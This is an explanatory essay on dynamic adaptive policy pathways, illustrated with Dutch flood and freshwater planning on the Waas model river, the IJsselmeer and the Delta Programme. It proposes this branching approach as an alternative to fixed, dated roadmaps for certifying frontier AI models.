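# Adaptive policy pathways as an alternative to single-path AI roadmaps

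## Planning back from a goal and planning by branches

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) is a method for making long-term plans when nobody can forecast future conditions. Researchers in the Netherlands developed it for managing dikes, rivers and fresh water, and published it in 2013. A DAPP plan contains several alternative sequences of measures that lead to the same objective. It also lists the conditions under which each measure stops working and the observations that should prompt planners to change course.

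Many roadmaps for governing artificial intelligence instead start from a desired end state, such as a world in which independent inspectors check every powerful AI system, and work back to one ordered list of steps with dates. Most of these roadmaps concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. Developers and governments find out what such a model can do through sets of tests called capability evaluations, for example of whether the model can break into a computer network without human help.

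### Working back from the end state

Backcasting means describing a desirable future and reasoning back from it to the actions it requires. The idea took hold in energy studies in the 1970s. Lovins wrote of "backward-looking analysis" in 1977, and Robinson coined "energy backcasting" in 1982 (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024, *Consolidating backcasting*). Kishita and colleagues reserve the word "backcasting" for goals that a society cannot reach by regular planning within its present structures. Backcasters start from the goal because forecasts that extend current trends may only help bring about the problems those trends cause.

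A fixed backward chain is the plainest plan that this reasoning can yield: one ordered sequence of steps from the end state back to today. Suppose a government wants every frontier model on its market to carry a safety certificate from an independent laboratory by January 2031. Its planners reckon that the laboratories need a year to test the models, that they need a year before that to gain accreditation, and that a standards body needs a year before that to write the tests. The law has to come first. Subtraction gives four dates:

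- January 2028: Parliament passes the law.
- January 2029: the standards body publishes the tests.
- January 2030: the laboratories gain accreditation.
- January 2031: every frontier model on the market has a certificate.

In general, if the goal date is $T$ and the steps after step $k$ take $d_{k+1}, \dots, d_n$ months, then step $k$ must finish by

$$t_k = T - (d_{k+1} + \dots + d_n).$$

Suppose Parliament passes the law ten months late, in November 2028. The standards body and the laboratories each still need a year, so the tests appear in November 2029, accreditation follows in November 2030 and the last certificate in November 2031. Every later date slips by ten months, even though no later step takes longer than planned. The planners can shorten a later step, for example by giving the standards body two months for its tests instead of twelve, or give up the goal date. Four spare months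 in the plan would reduce the slip at the end to six months, but to choose the right amount of slack, planners need a fair idea of how long the delays will be.

A chain can also fail when every step finishes on time. Suppose the tests examine one model at a time, and during 2029 developers begin to sell products in which hundreds of copies of a model work together. The laboratories keep to the schedule, and by January 2031 each model has a certificate that bears little relation to what people use. The planners have no instruction for this case because they wrote down when each step had to finish but not the conditions under which it would stop serving the goal.

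### Deep uncertainty

How much this matters depends on how well the planners can forecast. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker 2014) sorts uncertainty into four levels. At level 1, planners acknowledge uncertainty but do not measure it; they vary a model's inputs a little and see how its outputs change. At level 2, they can describe the uncertainty statistically, as a forecast with a confidence interval. At level 3, they can list several plausible futures but cannot assign probabilities to them. At level 4, they know only that they do not know.

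Walker equates level 4 with deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes the system, the probabilities of its important quantities, or the value of the possible outcomes. The certification plan meets all three conditions. Experts disagree about how test scores relate to real-world harm and how soon models will gain a given ability. Even if they settled both questions, they could still disagree about how to weigh a year's delay of a useful product against an accident that has never happened.

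For such cases, Walker finds four overlapping ways of planning in the literature. The first is to plan for the worst case, which is expensive and can still miss a surprise. The second is to accept damage and make sure recovery is quick. The third is to look for a single plan that does tolerably well across many futures, which he thinks works best at level 3. The fourth, which includes DAPP, is to prepare from the start to change the plan.

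### The vocabulary on one drawing

A hypothetical coastal town must keep its yearly chance of flooding below one in a thousand. It can raise its dike, broaden it, or move its houses inland. A route map in the *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* on climate adaptation consists of the same three options. The numbers that follow are made up.

The town's pathways map shows sea-level rise from left to right, from 0 to 150 centimetres, with a horizontal line for each of three measures. The line for the raised dike ends in a short upright bar at 50 centimetres, the line for the broadened dike ends in a bar at 100, and the line for moving inland runs off the page. Circles joined by upright strokes mark where the town can change from one measure to another. The drawing resembles a metro map, with measures as lines, switches as transfer stations and bars as terminals, except that travel goes only from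 left to right because the lines run through time.

The bar at 50 centimetres marks the raised dike's *tipping point*, the condition under which a measure no longer meets its objective. The chance of a flood rises gradually past one in a thousand there, with no sudden change. If the town council accepted a chance of one in five hundred, the bar would move to the right although neither the sea nor the dike had changed. Natural scientists use the term differently. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, describe tipping as an abrupt change in a system's output in response to slow changes in its input, as when a warming climate pushes an ice sheet into a new state. Van Ginkel (2020) notes both uses and a third in research on social transitions, where the term means a transformative change of strategy. Only the planning sense matters for a pathways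 map.

Below the map, the planners draw two time axes, one for a sea that rises 1 centimetre a year and one for a sea that rises 2. A measure's *sell-by date* is when it reaches its tipping point in a given scenario. Its *lead time* is the time from deciding on it to its taking effect. Broadening the dike has a lead time of ten years in this town, which covers land purchase, permits and construction. Subtracting the next measure's lead time from the current measure's sell-by date gives the *decision point*, the latest the town can choose the next measure and still have it working in time.

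| Raised dike | Slow rise (1 cm a year) | Fast rise (2 cm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Sell-by date | year 50 | year 25 |
| Decision point for broadening | year 40 | year 15 |
| Sea-level rise at the decision point | 40 cm | 30 cm |

The tipping point is the same in both columns, but the dates are far apart. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), the founding paper of the method, requires only an approximate sell-by date, with an average, an earliest and a latest estimate.

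A *signpost* is a quantity or event that planners monitor to learn which future is unfolding. The town could count its floods, but with a flood expected less than once in a thousand years it would wait far too long for a second data point. Haasnoot and colleagues make the same point about peak river flows, whose natural swings hide any trend, whereas sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easier to follow. So the town watches average sea level. The *trigger* is the value of the signpost at which a prepared action starts. Because the town does not know which column of the table it is living in, it sets the trigger for the fast one:

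$$\text{trigger} = \text{tipping point} - \text{fastest plausible rate} \times \text{lead time} = 50 - 2 \times 10 = 30 \text{ cm}.$$

If the sea rises slowly, it reaches the 30-centimetre trigger in year 30, and the town's caution leads it to start building ten years earlier than necessary. If the sea rises at 3 centimetres a year, the trigger comes too late, because only 20 centimetres and less than seven years then remain. The trigger protects the town only against rates that planners considered plausible when they set it.

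Authors use these terms differently. Haasnoot and colleagues place decision points where the preferred routes of different parties diverge on the map. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a New Zealand study, the trigger is the decision point, and an earlier "signal" warns that the trigger is near. But they all distinguish the moment to act from the moment of failure.

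*Lock-in* occurs when earlier choices have closed off later options or made them very costly. If the town lets people build houses against the inner foot of the dike, it will be hard to widen the dike later. An *enabling action* is taken now only to keep a later option available. Here the council would keep a strip of land behind the dike free of buildings, which doesn't improve safety today but keeps the middle line on the map.

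### How the method arose

In 2006 the Dutch meteorological institute published new national climate scenarios. Regulations had to change, and planners had to update every strategic plan based on the old ones. The national government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any particular set of scenarios, so that the next set would not require the same work again.

Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, started at the "opposite end of the effect chain" from the usual analysis, which took a climate scenario and worked out its impacts. They asked how much change the existing strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour could withstand before missing their objectives, and only then used the scenarios to see when that might happen. A new scenario therefore changes only the estimated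 timing. They also found that climate change was more likely to threaten the fresh water supply of the western Netherlands than to flood the region, which a study of flooding alone would have missed. Policymakers found it useful to hear uncertainty expressed as the number of years a strategy would last. Werners, van Slobbe and colleagues, in *Turning points in climate change adaptation*, describe the same shift, from asking what impacts climate change might have to asking whether it makes a policy fail.

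Haasnoot and others turned the tipping points into maps of successive measures, an approach called adaptation pathways. The approach lacked a method for turning these maps into a plan that an official could carry out.

Walker and others had outlined such a procedure, called adaptive policymaking, in 2001. Planners assemble a basic plan, list the ways it could fail, and take some protective actions at once. For the failures that remain uncertain, they choose signposts to monitor and give each one a trigger and a prepared response. The response can defend the plan, correct it, or exploit an unexpected opportunity. If the plan's main assumptions fail, planners reassess the whole plan. The procedure gave planners one basic plan and little guidance on the order of measures.

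Haasnoot and colleagues joined the two in 2013, putting the triggers on the map. Their paper counts ten steps, and later presentations of the method condense them to seven:

1. Planners and stakeholders describe the system, define success as measurable targets, and list the main uncertainties.
2. They test the present policy against many plausible futures to find the conditions under which it misses a target.
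3. They collect further measures, work out the tipping point and sell-by dates of each, and discard those that do not help.
4. They combine the remaining measures into pathways, draw the map, and compare the routes on cost, side effects and the options each leaves open.
5. They choose preferred pathways and settle the initial actions, the enabling actions, the signposts and the triggers.
6. They carry out the initial and enabling actions.
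7. They monitor the signposts, and start, change or stop measures when a trigger value arrives.

Steps 2 to 4 can require heavy calculation, which researchers have worked through for an invented river, the Waas. Planners often start with expert judgement, which is simpler.

The 2013 paper does not show that such plans turn out better than others. It applies the method to a simplified version of a real Dutch problem and presents the result as an illustration and a first tentative test. It also quotes an older warning that neither short-term results nor the outcome of a single plan can prove a planning method, unless a competing plan is carried out alongside it. That standard is hard to meet for a delta and at least as hard to meet for AI policy.

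### Where the two kinds of plan differ

Both kinds of planner begin by defining success, but they differ in how many routes they keep and in whether they set dates at the start or derive them. A planner using a fixed backward chain keeps one route and counts back from the goal date to get the earlier dates. A planner using a pathways map keeps every route that meets the objective at an acceptable cost until a decision point forces a choice. This planner starts from conditions (such as 50 centimetres), lead times and scenarios, and works out a different set of dates for each scenario.

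Both kinds of planning involve lead times, so decisions can still come too late in a plan with branches. If the town misses its decision point, it can no longer have the broader dike ready in time, and a parliament that acts ten months late can likewise close a route in an AI plan. But branching lets planners see beforehand which route would close, when, and which routes would remain.

The branching method requires its users to define their target more precisely at the start. Without a figure for acceptable flood risk, they cannot draw a bar at 50 centimetres. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague, and suggest exploring several versions of the target so that the parties can discuss what each would imply. They add that the map works best when one main objective covers the problem. "Safe AI" is not yet specific enough to serve as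 a target, and a certificate won't be either until someone specifies what a model must pass to earn it.

These arguments apply to a fixed backward chain, which results when a planner stops after the first route, and not to backcasting as its practitioners understand it. Kishita and colleagues note that some backcasting studies use one vision and others use several, and report that since 2010 researchers have increasingly combined backcasting with other methods, including adaptive management. Kok (2011) combined it with exploratory scenarios in work on Europe's fresh waters. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, presents backcasting as a way to identify strategic choices and windows of opportunity, which is close to looking for decision points. *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management* (van der Voorn, Quist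 and Loorbach, 2026) goes further and makes exploring several pathways and switches between them part of the approach itself.

Van der Voorn and colleagues also criticise step-by-step adaptation, arguing that managers who use it tend to optimise the system they already have and may strengthen path dependencies they ought to break. In their view, only a picture of a different future gives the steps a direction. This is a strong objection, because a pathways map contains only the measures that somebody proposed in step 3. The town's third line, moving inland, is on the map because its planners were willing to consider a town somewhere else. DAPP's developers reply that discussing the limits of each measure pushes people to consider drastic ones. That is plausible, but it depends on who takes part. A planner can reasonably use backcasting to identify a distant goal and DAPP to find routes to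 it.

The method requires more than one workable measure, and the relevant trend must be visible before it does harm. Measures must also take effect quickly compared with how fast conditions change. The invented town had at least fifteen years before it had to choose its next dike, whereas frontier AI developers release new models several times a year.

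## The method step by step on a model river, the Waas

The Waas is an invented river based on a stretch of the Waal, a branch of the Rhine in the Netherlands. *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas* (Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2012) uses it to try out pathways on something simpler than a real delta. Embankments line the river, and ships carry farm produce and industrial goods down it to a port on the coast. In a 2019 book chapter, Haasnoot and others used the Waas to illustrate all seven steps of DAPP. They addressed only one problem, that the water gets too shallow for ships in dry spells.

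### A target and thirty futures

In step 1 the planners define success. Over the past 25 years the Waas was too shallow for shipping on 29 days a year on average, a figure based on real Dutch data. The target is to keep this below 2% of the year, or about 7 days. A measure reaches its tipping point when the river misses the target four years in a row, so one dry summer doesn't count as failure.

The main uncertainty is the climate. The planners take three scenarios from the Dutch meteorological institute: no climate change, a low-end scenario with 1°C of warming by 2100 and slightly wetter summers, and a high-end scenario with 2°C of warming and 19% less summer rain. The year-to-year variation in river flow is large compared with the climate trend, so a chance run of wet summers could make a weak measure look good. To account for this, the planners generate ten weather series for each scenario,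 which gives 30 futures from 2000 to 2100.

Testing one measure against all of them requires simulating the river for 3,000 years, and detailed hydrological models are too slow for that. Haasnoot and colleagues built a fast, simplified model from the results of the detailed ones. It uses rainfall to calculate river flow, flow to calculate water depth, and depth to calculate the share of the year in which a ship of a given size can sail.

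In step 2 the planners test the present policy, under which ships of 6,000 tonnes use the river. It reaches its tipping point in 2003 in all three scenarios, which means they need a new measure at once. The runs begin in 2000, so 2003 is the earliest that four bad years in a row could end. The policy fails just as early without climate change, so climate change isn't the cause.

### Four measures and nine routes

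In step 3 they collect four measures and run each one through the 30 futures. The years under the scenarios are medians.

| Measure | Cost | Tipping point without climate change or in the low-end scenario | Tipping point in the high-end scenario | Earliest tipping point in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ships (300 tonnes) | €40 million | after 2100 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
| Medium ships (3,000 tonnes) | €40 million | 2004 | 2004 | 2004 |
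| Small-scale dredging | €0.015–0.02 million a year | after 2100 | 2082 | 2077 |
| Large-scale dredging | €0.18–0.22 million a year | after 2100 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

Medium ships gain the planners only one year. Small-scale dredging is the only measure whose lifetime depends on the climate. This is easy to miss because its median tipping point across all 30 futures lies beyond 2100, so a map drawn from the median alone would show no tipping point for it.

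The 2019 chapter gives the dredging costs as yearly amounts, but the 2012 study lists the same figures as totals for a hundred years. The ranking is the same either way, because even at the yearly rate, a century of large-scale dredging costs about €20 million, half the price of a new fleet.

In step 4 the planners connect the measures into a pathways map. Four lines branch off where the present policy ends. Medium ships stay on the map because, together with small-scale dredging, they meet the target until 2100 even in the high-end scenario. The planners score each of the nine routes for the high-end scenario. More plus signs under cost mean a more expensive route, and minus signs under side effects mean harm, for example to the river's ecology.

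| Route | First measure | Later measure | Cost | Benefit | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small ships | none | +++ | + | 0 |
| 2–5 | Medium ships | another measure almost at once | +++ to +++++ | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | Small-scale dredging | small ships, or medium ships with continued dredging | +++ | 0 | − |
| 8 | Small-scale dredging | large-scale dredging | + | + | −−− |
| 9 | Large-scale dredging | none | ++ | + | −−− |

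The planners prefer routes 6, 7 and 8, which all begin with small-scale dredging. The scores alone do not justify this preference. Route 1 has the same cost mark as routes 6 and 7, a better mark for benefit and no side effects. Route 8 is cheap but shares the worst mark for side effects. The preference depends mostly on when the planners have to spend the money and what they can still do afterwards, neither of which is in the table.

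Route 1 costs €40 million at the start. On routes 6 and 7 the planners buy ships only if the climate follows the high-end scenario, and they would do so in about 2082. In the other two scenarios small-scale dredging lasts the century. At an assumed discount rate of 3% a year, €40 million in 2082 is worth about €4 million in 2004.

Routes 1 and 9 meet the target in all 30 futures, but Haasnoot and co-authors mark both down because they reduce flexibility and lead to lock-in. The lock-in is clear for ships, since shipping companies that have replaced their fleet cannot get the money back if the summers stay wet. It is less clear for dredging, which the planners could scale down in any year. The stronger objection to route 9 is that it involves more dredging than necessary for most of the century, with the resulting side effects.

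The case for starting small also depends on low switching costs. In 2012, Haasnoot and colleagues assumed that planners could move from small-scale dredging to any of the other measures at no extra cost. The 2019 chapter reports later work in which switching costs made some pathways considerably less attractive.

In step 5 the planners write the plan. They will start small-scale dredging now and keep the later measures of routes 6, 7 and 8 open. The enabling actions are to measure how often flows are low, pass environmental protections, and find places for the dredged soil. Later, if the tipping point seems near and they favour route 6 or 7, they can require shipping companies to replace ageing vessels with smaller ones. In steps 6 and 7 they begin dredging and monitoring, and review the plan as the data come in.

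The example gives no trigger value and no lead time for replacing the fleet, so it has no decision point. If replacement took 15 years (an invented figure), the planners would have to decide by 2062 to finish by the earliest failure in any run.

### Letting a computer look for routes

A person can draw a map with four measures by hand, but researchers studying floods on the same river had twenty, including higher dikes, side channels that give the river more room, floating houses and earlier evacuation alarms. Three measures in a row already allow 8,000 sequences, each of which also needs rules for when to move to the next measure. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) used a computer search method they had first tried in 2015.

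The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate pathways, recombines and alters them, and retains the better ones over many generations. Each candidate has up to three measures and two switching rules, for example "start the next measure if a large flood has occurred in the past five years". In 2015 the researchers ran each candidate through 150 futures that differed in climate, land use, dike strength, flood damage and the effect of the measures. The search took about a week on one workstation. It produced 74 pathways that no other candidate beat on cost, casualties and flood damage together, which the researchers reduced to 11 by merging near-duplicates.

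These 11 were either very expensive and effective or very cheap and much less so, and none had more than two measures. The researchers suspected their own scoring formula, in which lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \text{median} \times (\text{interquartile range} + 1).$$

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results. Suppose one plan costs €100 million in every future, while another costs €100 million in half the futures and €50 million in the rest. The second plan's median is 75 and its interquartile range is 50, so its score is 75 × 51 = 3,825, against 100 × 1 = 100 for the first plan. The formula therefore ranks the first plan as better, even though the second never costs more. The main financial advantage of an adaptive plan is that it costs less in mild futures, and the formula penalized these savings.

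In 2016 the researchers scored the average and the spread separately. They tested 1,000 candidates on 200 futures each, for a total of 200,000 runs, and again ended with 11 pathways. Some were nearly as effective as the most expensive ones and cost much less on average, but their costs varied more between futures.

The pathway maps differed by scenario. Dikes built for a once-in-500-years flow, with an extra half metre of height, lasted 50 to 75 years depending on the climate, while small or medium side channels lasted only a few years. The layout of the maps also depended on whether towns grew or shrank, so planners on the Waas would have to monitor land use as well as water.

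The 2015 search also found useful measures that earlier studies had discarded because they performed badly on their own. Planners who screen measures one at a time in step 3 can miss good combinations, as they would have with the medium ships.

### Robust Decision Making on the same river

Kwakkel and colleagues wanted to compare this search with Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method Lempert and others had proposed. In RDM, an analyst starts with a candidate plan, runs it through thousands of futures, and uses a statistical algorithm to find the combinations of conditions in which it does badly. The analyst then repairs the plan and tests it again.

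They began with 5,000 futures and no new flood measures. In 972 of these futures, flood damage over the century exceeded €50 billion. The algorithm identified one combination, severe climate change with further urban growth, that covered 91% of these cases. About 90% of the futures with that combination exceeded this limit. The researchers then tried several measures, tightened the limit to €10 billion, and looked for the conditions in which the best two still failed. Neither higher dikes nor side channels were enough on their own. In a third round, they combined and strengthened measures and found that climate and land use still explained many of the failures.

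This suggested making the next step conditional. In the last round, the planners first build dikes for the once-in-500-years flow, then for the once-in-1,000-years flow only if a signpost points to severe climate change. The signpost is the number of days a year on which the river carries less than 1,200 cubic metres a second, averaged over 30 years. The planners use low flow because low-flow days, unlike extreme floods, occur often enough to reveal a trend. The two plans with this signpost reduced costs, damage and casualties further.

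A 30-year average changes slowly, so under a steady trend it describes conditions about 15 years earlier. The planners can accept this delay because the first dikes last for 50 years or more.

The two methods led to different results, and the only solution that appeared in both was raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard. With RDM, the researchers tested 14 plans in 70,000 runs and arrived at one adaptive plan. The search covered far more of the possible plans, but the researchers had to specify all measures and rules beforehand, and the rules reacted only after a flood. When Kwakkel and colleagues scored the RDM plan by the search's criteria, none of the 11 pathways beat it on all of them.

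They concluded that the methods complement each other, and later combined them on a real lake. *Designing Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways using Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2017) describes that work. According to *Supporting DMDU* (Kwakkel and Haasnoot, 2019), DAPP gives an adaptive plan its structure, and RDM gives analysts a repeatable way to design one. RDM doesn't require branches, so the planners of the AI certification scheme could use it to look for conditions in which their four dates would no longer serve the goal, if they had a model to run the scheme on.

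### What a model test can show

DAPP's founding paper quotes a standard of proof from a 1993 work by Dewar and others, which requires a rival plan to be carried out in parallel. That is impossible in the real Rhine delta, but on the Waas researchers can test rival plans under the same century of weather as often as they like. Haasnoot and colleagues accept such virtual worlds as one source of evidence, alongside planning practice and theoretical argument.

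The RDM experiment comes closest to Dewar's standard, since it tested plans with and without a climate signpost against the same range of futures, and those with it did better. But the researchers designed the better plans after seeing where the others had failed, and the test futures came from the same ranges. Even the simpler plans were not fixed, because the model updates the design height of the dikes as it records new river flows. None of these experiments compared a fixed backward chain with a pathways map. Kwakkel and colleagues also compared only the written plans and the work of drafting them, not how a plan fares once a government adopts it.

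Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe a model run as a what-if experiment that shows how the real system would behave if the model's assumptions were correct. Some of the assumptions about the Waas are rough. The researchers let dike strength and flood damage vary by 10% either way for illustration, and used expert judgement to check that the results were plausible. The 2012 study treats shipping and floods separately because the measures for one do not affect the other, which is rarely true of a real river. Still, the model builds on validated models of a similar river. AI policymakers have no comparable model of how a rule for developers changes the harm that AI systems cause.

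The model also leaves out politics. When a switching rule applies, the next measure starts without a minister having to find the money or defend the decision. When the 2012 researchers let people manage the river in a workshop, the participants responded to floods and droughts after they happened instead of preparing for a changing climate. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a real planner might not act on a trigger as promptly as in the model.

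In a 2012 study, Haasnoot and colleagues repeated the analysis for three outlooks on life, each with its own targets. People who put nature and equality first accepted twice the flood damage that the planners' standard allowed, and people who trusted markets and technology accepted half the standard. For the flood measures, the sell-by dates differed more between these outlooks than between the climate scenarios, a result that probably holds beyond the Waas. Even with a perfect climate forecast, the planners would have had to agree on how much damage to tolerate before they could settle when to act.

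### When the method is useful

Haasnoot and co-authors expect an adaptive approach such as DAPP to be particularly useful when uncertainty over the planning period is large enough to affect the decision. Planners also need alternatives, or at least the ability to decide in stages. Their choices should have long-lasting consequences, and early choices should restrict later ones, because otherwise they could improvise without losing much. Some measures should also reach their tipping points within the planning period. If small ships had been the only option on the Waas, they would have lasted past 2100 in every run and the map would have had a single line.

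Measures must also take effect quickly compared with the rate of change. The 2012 study allowed four years to put a flood measure in place, while dikes for the once-in-500-years flow lasted a median of 57 years. The planners could therefore wait for decades of data and still build the next measure in time.

Finally, planners must be able to detect the trend early enough. Haasnoot and co-authors want signals to be timely, so that the next measure works before the present one fails, and reliable, with no missed signals or false alarms. These aims conflict, because averaging river flows over 30 years filters out most false alarms but also delays detection of a real trend. If the first dikes on the Waas lasted ten years instead of fifty, the planners would have to use a much shorter average and accept that they would sometimes build dikes they did not need.

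## The Dutch delta: from the IJsselmeer plan to the 2026 review

The planners on the invented Waas had one target and four measures. In the real Rhine delta, planners must both prevent floods and store enough fresh water for the summer, and a measure that serves one purpose can obstruct the other. Haasnoot and colleagues chose an area with this conflict, the IJsselmeer, when they first illustrated DAPP in 2013. The IJsselmeer is a lake northeast of Amsterdam, and the Afsluitdijk dam separates it from the Wadden Sea.

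### Two ways to drain a lake

The IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, feeds the IJsselmeer. In dry periods, water managers supply large parts of the country from this lake and the neighbouring Markermeer, mainly for irrigation and for flushing salt out of waterways. In winter, they release excess water through sluices in the dam when the sea is lower than the lake.

Haasnoot and colleagues defined success as no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with water shortages at most about once in ten years, the rate at the time. They also required that the plan not harm nature, because of European environmental law. In their scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population, then 16 million, falls to 12 million or grows to 24 million.

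As the sea rises, the sluices can drain the IJsselmeer less often. Planners can raise the lake and its dikes along with the sea, so that water keeps flowing out by gravity. This option works until after 2100 and stores extra water for droughts, but it costs more and harms nature in the shallows. Planners can instead keep the lake at its present level and build large pumps, which cost less and work until about 2100 but store no extra fresh water.

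Choosing pumps also rules out every freshwater measure that depends on a higher lake. The table shows how this affects the options. Lake levels are relative to the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. More plus signs mean a higher cost.

| Freshwater measure | Sell-by date | Cost | Still possible with pumps and an unchanged lake level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | ++ | no |
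| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | + | no |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | 0 | no |
| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods and adapt structures | 2100 | ++ | yes |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods with existing structures | 2060–2070 | + | yes |
| Send more Rhine water down the IJssel | 2040 | 0 | yes |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | + | yes |
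| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | ++ | yes |
| Change land use | after 2100 | + | yes |

If the Netherlands relies on pumps, the only measures that last beyond 2100 require farmers to grow something else or give up land. A decision about winter floods therefore partly settles who will have to adapt to summer droughts. The lake also depends on choices made elsewhere in the river system. If planners send more water down the IJssel, less flows west to hold back the salt near Rotterdam, and the freshwater inlet at Gouda becomes less reliable, unless the government closes off the river mouth.

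The researchers estimated that the current plan would meet its objectives for about 30 years and that improving it would add about ten. Because they had no fast model of the lower delta, they combined expert judgement with earlier model results for 2050 and 2100, and assumed that climate and society would change at a steady pace.

The first estimate was that the current plan would last 30 years. Later model runs showed that the routes on the map would allow a shortage only about once in 100 years, a much stricter standard than the once in ten years in the definition of success. With the intended target, the plan lasts about 50 years, so the strictness of the target can matter as much as the climate, as it did on the Waas.

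Haasnoot and colleagues then drew preferred routes for people with three different outlooks. People who favour government control would manage the lake level, those who put nature and equality first would reduce demand for water, and those who trust markets would develop better crops and more efficient techniques. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

The plan also included enabling actions. The lake's level would not need to rise much before 2080, but the government could keep that option open by allowing only adaptable buildings outside the dikes. The researchers expected larger changes to be easier when sluices or dams needed maintenance anyway and after a dry year, when public support would probably be higher, and both conditions were present in the Netherlands in 2026.

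### A yearly proposal, a six-year review and a fund

The Delta Programme later included the IJsselmeer example in its guide to adaptive planning. The programme began in 2010 and grew out of the advice of a commission that the government set up in 2007. Parliament passed a Delta Act following that advice. Wim Kuijken, who then led the programme, said it should keep options open and avoid lock-in.

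The delta commissioner, a government official, leads the programme and proposes measures every year for flood safety, fresh water and the adaptation of towns and land. Article 4.10 of the Water Act requires this proposal, as the infrastructure and water minister noted when presenting the 2026 edition in *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025). The minister sends the proposal to parliament in September, alongside the national budget and with the cabinet's response.

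Every six years the programme's partners also review, or "recalibrate", its long-term course, which consists of national "delta decisions" dating from 2014 and a preferred strategy for each region. The proposals from the first recalibration appeared in the Delta Programme 2021, and the second is the basis of the Delta Programme 2027, according to the programme's website (Deltaprogramma, 2026). Between reviews, a signal group of experts from Dutch research institutes advises the commissioner on outside developments that could require a change of course. The Delta Fund pays for large works such as dike reinforcement, sluice maintenance and freshwater supply projects.

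Unlike a review on a fixed calendar, a trigger can start an action in any year. In a plan with only a six-year review, a trend that becomes visible just after one review could go unreviewed for almost six years. The yearly proposal and the signal group shorten that delay. However, a scheduled review makes officials reopen the plan even when no indicator has changed, and they may then notice something that nobody had chosen to monitor.

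Six years is short compared with the lifespan of a storm surge barrier, so the delay does the Dutch little harm. A similar cycle would be much too slow for frontier AI rules.

### Choosing what to monitor

The policy norm itself often fails the two tests that signals had to pass on the Waas, timeliness and reliability, even though it is the obvious signpost. If the target allows one water shortage in ten years, for example, planners could count shortages.

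A small calculation shows why this works badly. Suppose planners decide to act if they count two or more shortages in a decade. Suppose also that the chance of a shortage is still one in ten each year and that the years are independent. They will then count two or more with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26.$$

So they have about a one in four chance of a false alarm. Now suppose the yearly chance has doubled to one in five. They will count fewer than two shortages, and so miss the change, with probability

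$$0.8^{10} + 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.38.$$

If they count for 30 years and act on five or more shortages, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 18% and the chance of missing the change to about 26%. That is a modest improvement for 20 more years of waiting. Counting works even less well for flood standards because, as in the invented town, the floods are too rare. Some Dutch dikes had to withstand a water level expected only once in 1,250 years.

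The norm is a good target because it describes what people want to avoid, but planners learn little from counting breaches, which they hope will be few. For water demand, Haasnoot and colleagues suggested monitoring the area of farmland and the crops grown on it. They also suggested monitoring changes in society, such as how much flood or drought risk people accept, because these changes alter the target.

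Indirect signposts also have a weakness, because planners need to know how crop area relates to water demand, and that relation can change, for instance if farmers irrigate the same crops more heavily. Governments face a similar choice in AI policy. They can count serious accidents, which are rare and come late, or track test scores, which are available early but measure harm only indirectly.

### Defences tested against metres instead of years

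In 2019 the Dutch government started six years of research under the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme. Various groups had been urging the government to make early decisions about the whole delta, such as damming the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the sea. In a note to the minister, officials at the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) described this pressure as an important reason for the research.

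The researchers took fixed amounts of sea-level rise, from 0.5 to 5 metres, and examined at each one whether the present flood defences, sandy coast and freshwater supply would still be adequate. Drainage reaches its limits first. Below half a metre of rise, some sluices already have less opportunity to drain by gravity, and in the end pumps have to take over completely. The minister, Vincent Karremans, listed the levels at which this happens when he reported the results to parliament in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026):

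| Location | Sea-level rise from which drainage depends on pumps |
|---|---|
| IJmuiden, on the coast west of Amsterdam | 0.4 m |
| Afsluitdijk | 0.8–1.0 m |
| Krammer locks, in the southwest | 1.5 m |
| Bath, near the Belgian border | about 2.5 m |

The flood defences last much longer. The present combination of dikes and storm surge barriers, which stay open in normal weather, can technically cope with at least 3 metres of sea level rise, and the officials thought it would probably cope with 5, but only with enough sand, clay, space, money and staff. At 1 metre of rise, 60% of the main flood defences, or more than 2,100 kilometres, would have to be higher and wider than in 2050.

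Shortly before the programme ended, Dutch media and members of parliament were discussing news that climate scientists would drop their highest emissions scenario. Karremans replied that new scenarios would not affect the findings. The researchers had based their tests on water levels because the scenarios change regularly. New scenarios only change when the water is expected to reach a given level, and therefore when officials must start preparing.

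At IJmuiden, pumps have to take over once the sea has risen 0.4 metres, whether that takes 40 years or 100. Kwadijk and colleagues proposed in 2010 that policies be tested against amounts of change rather than dates, and the programme applied this idea to an entire national water system. A government could test AI rules the same way by asking which would still work if a model could do a week's or a month's work unaided, and leave the dates to forecasters.

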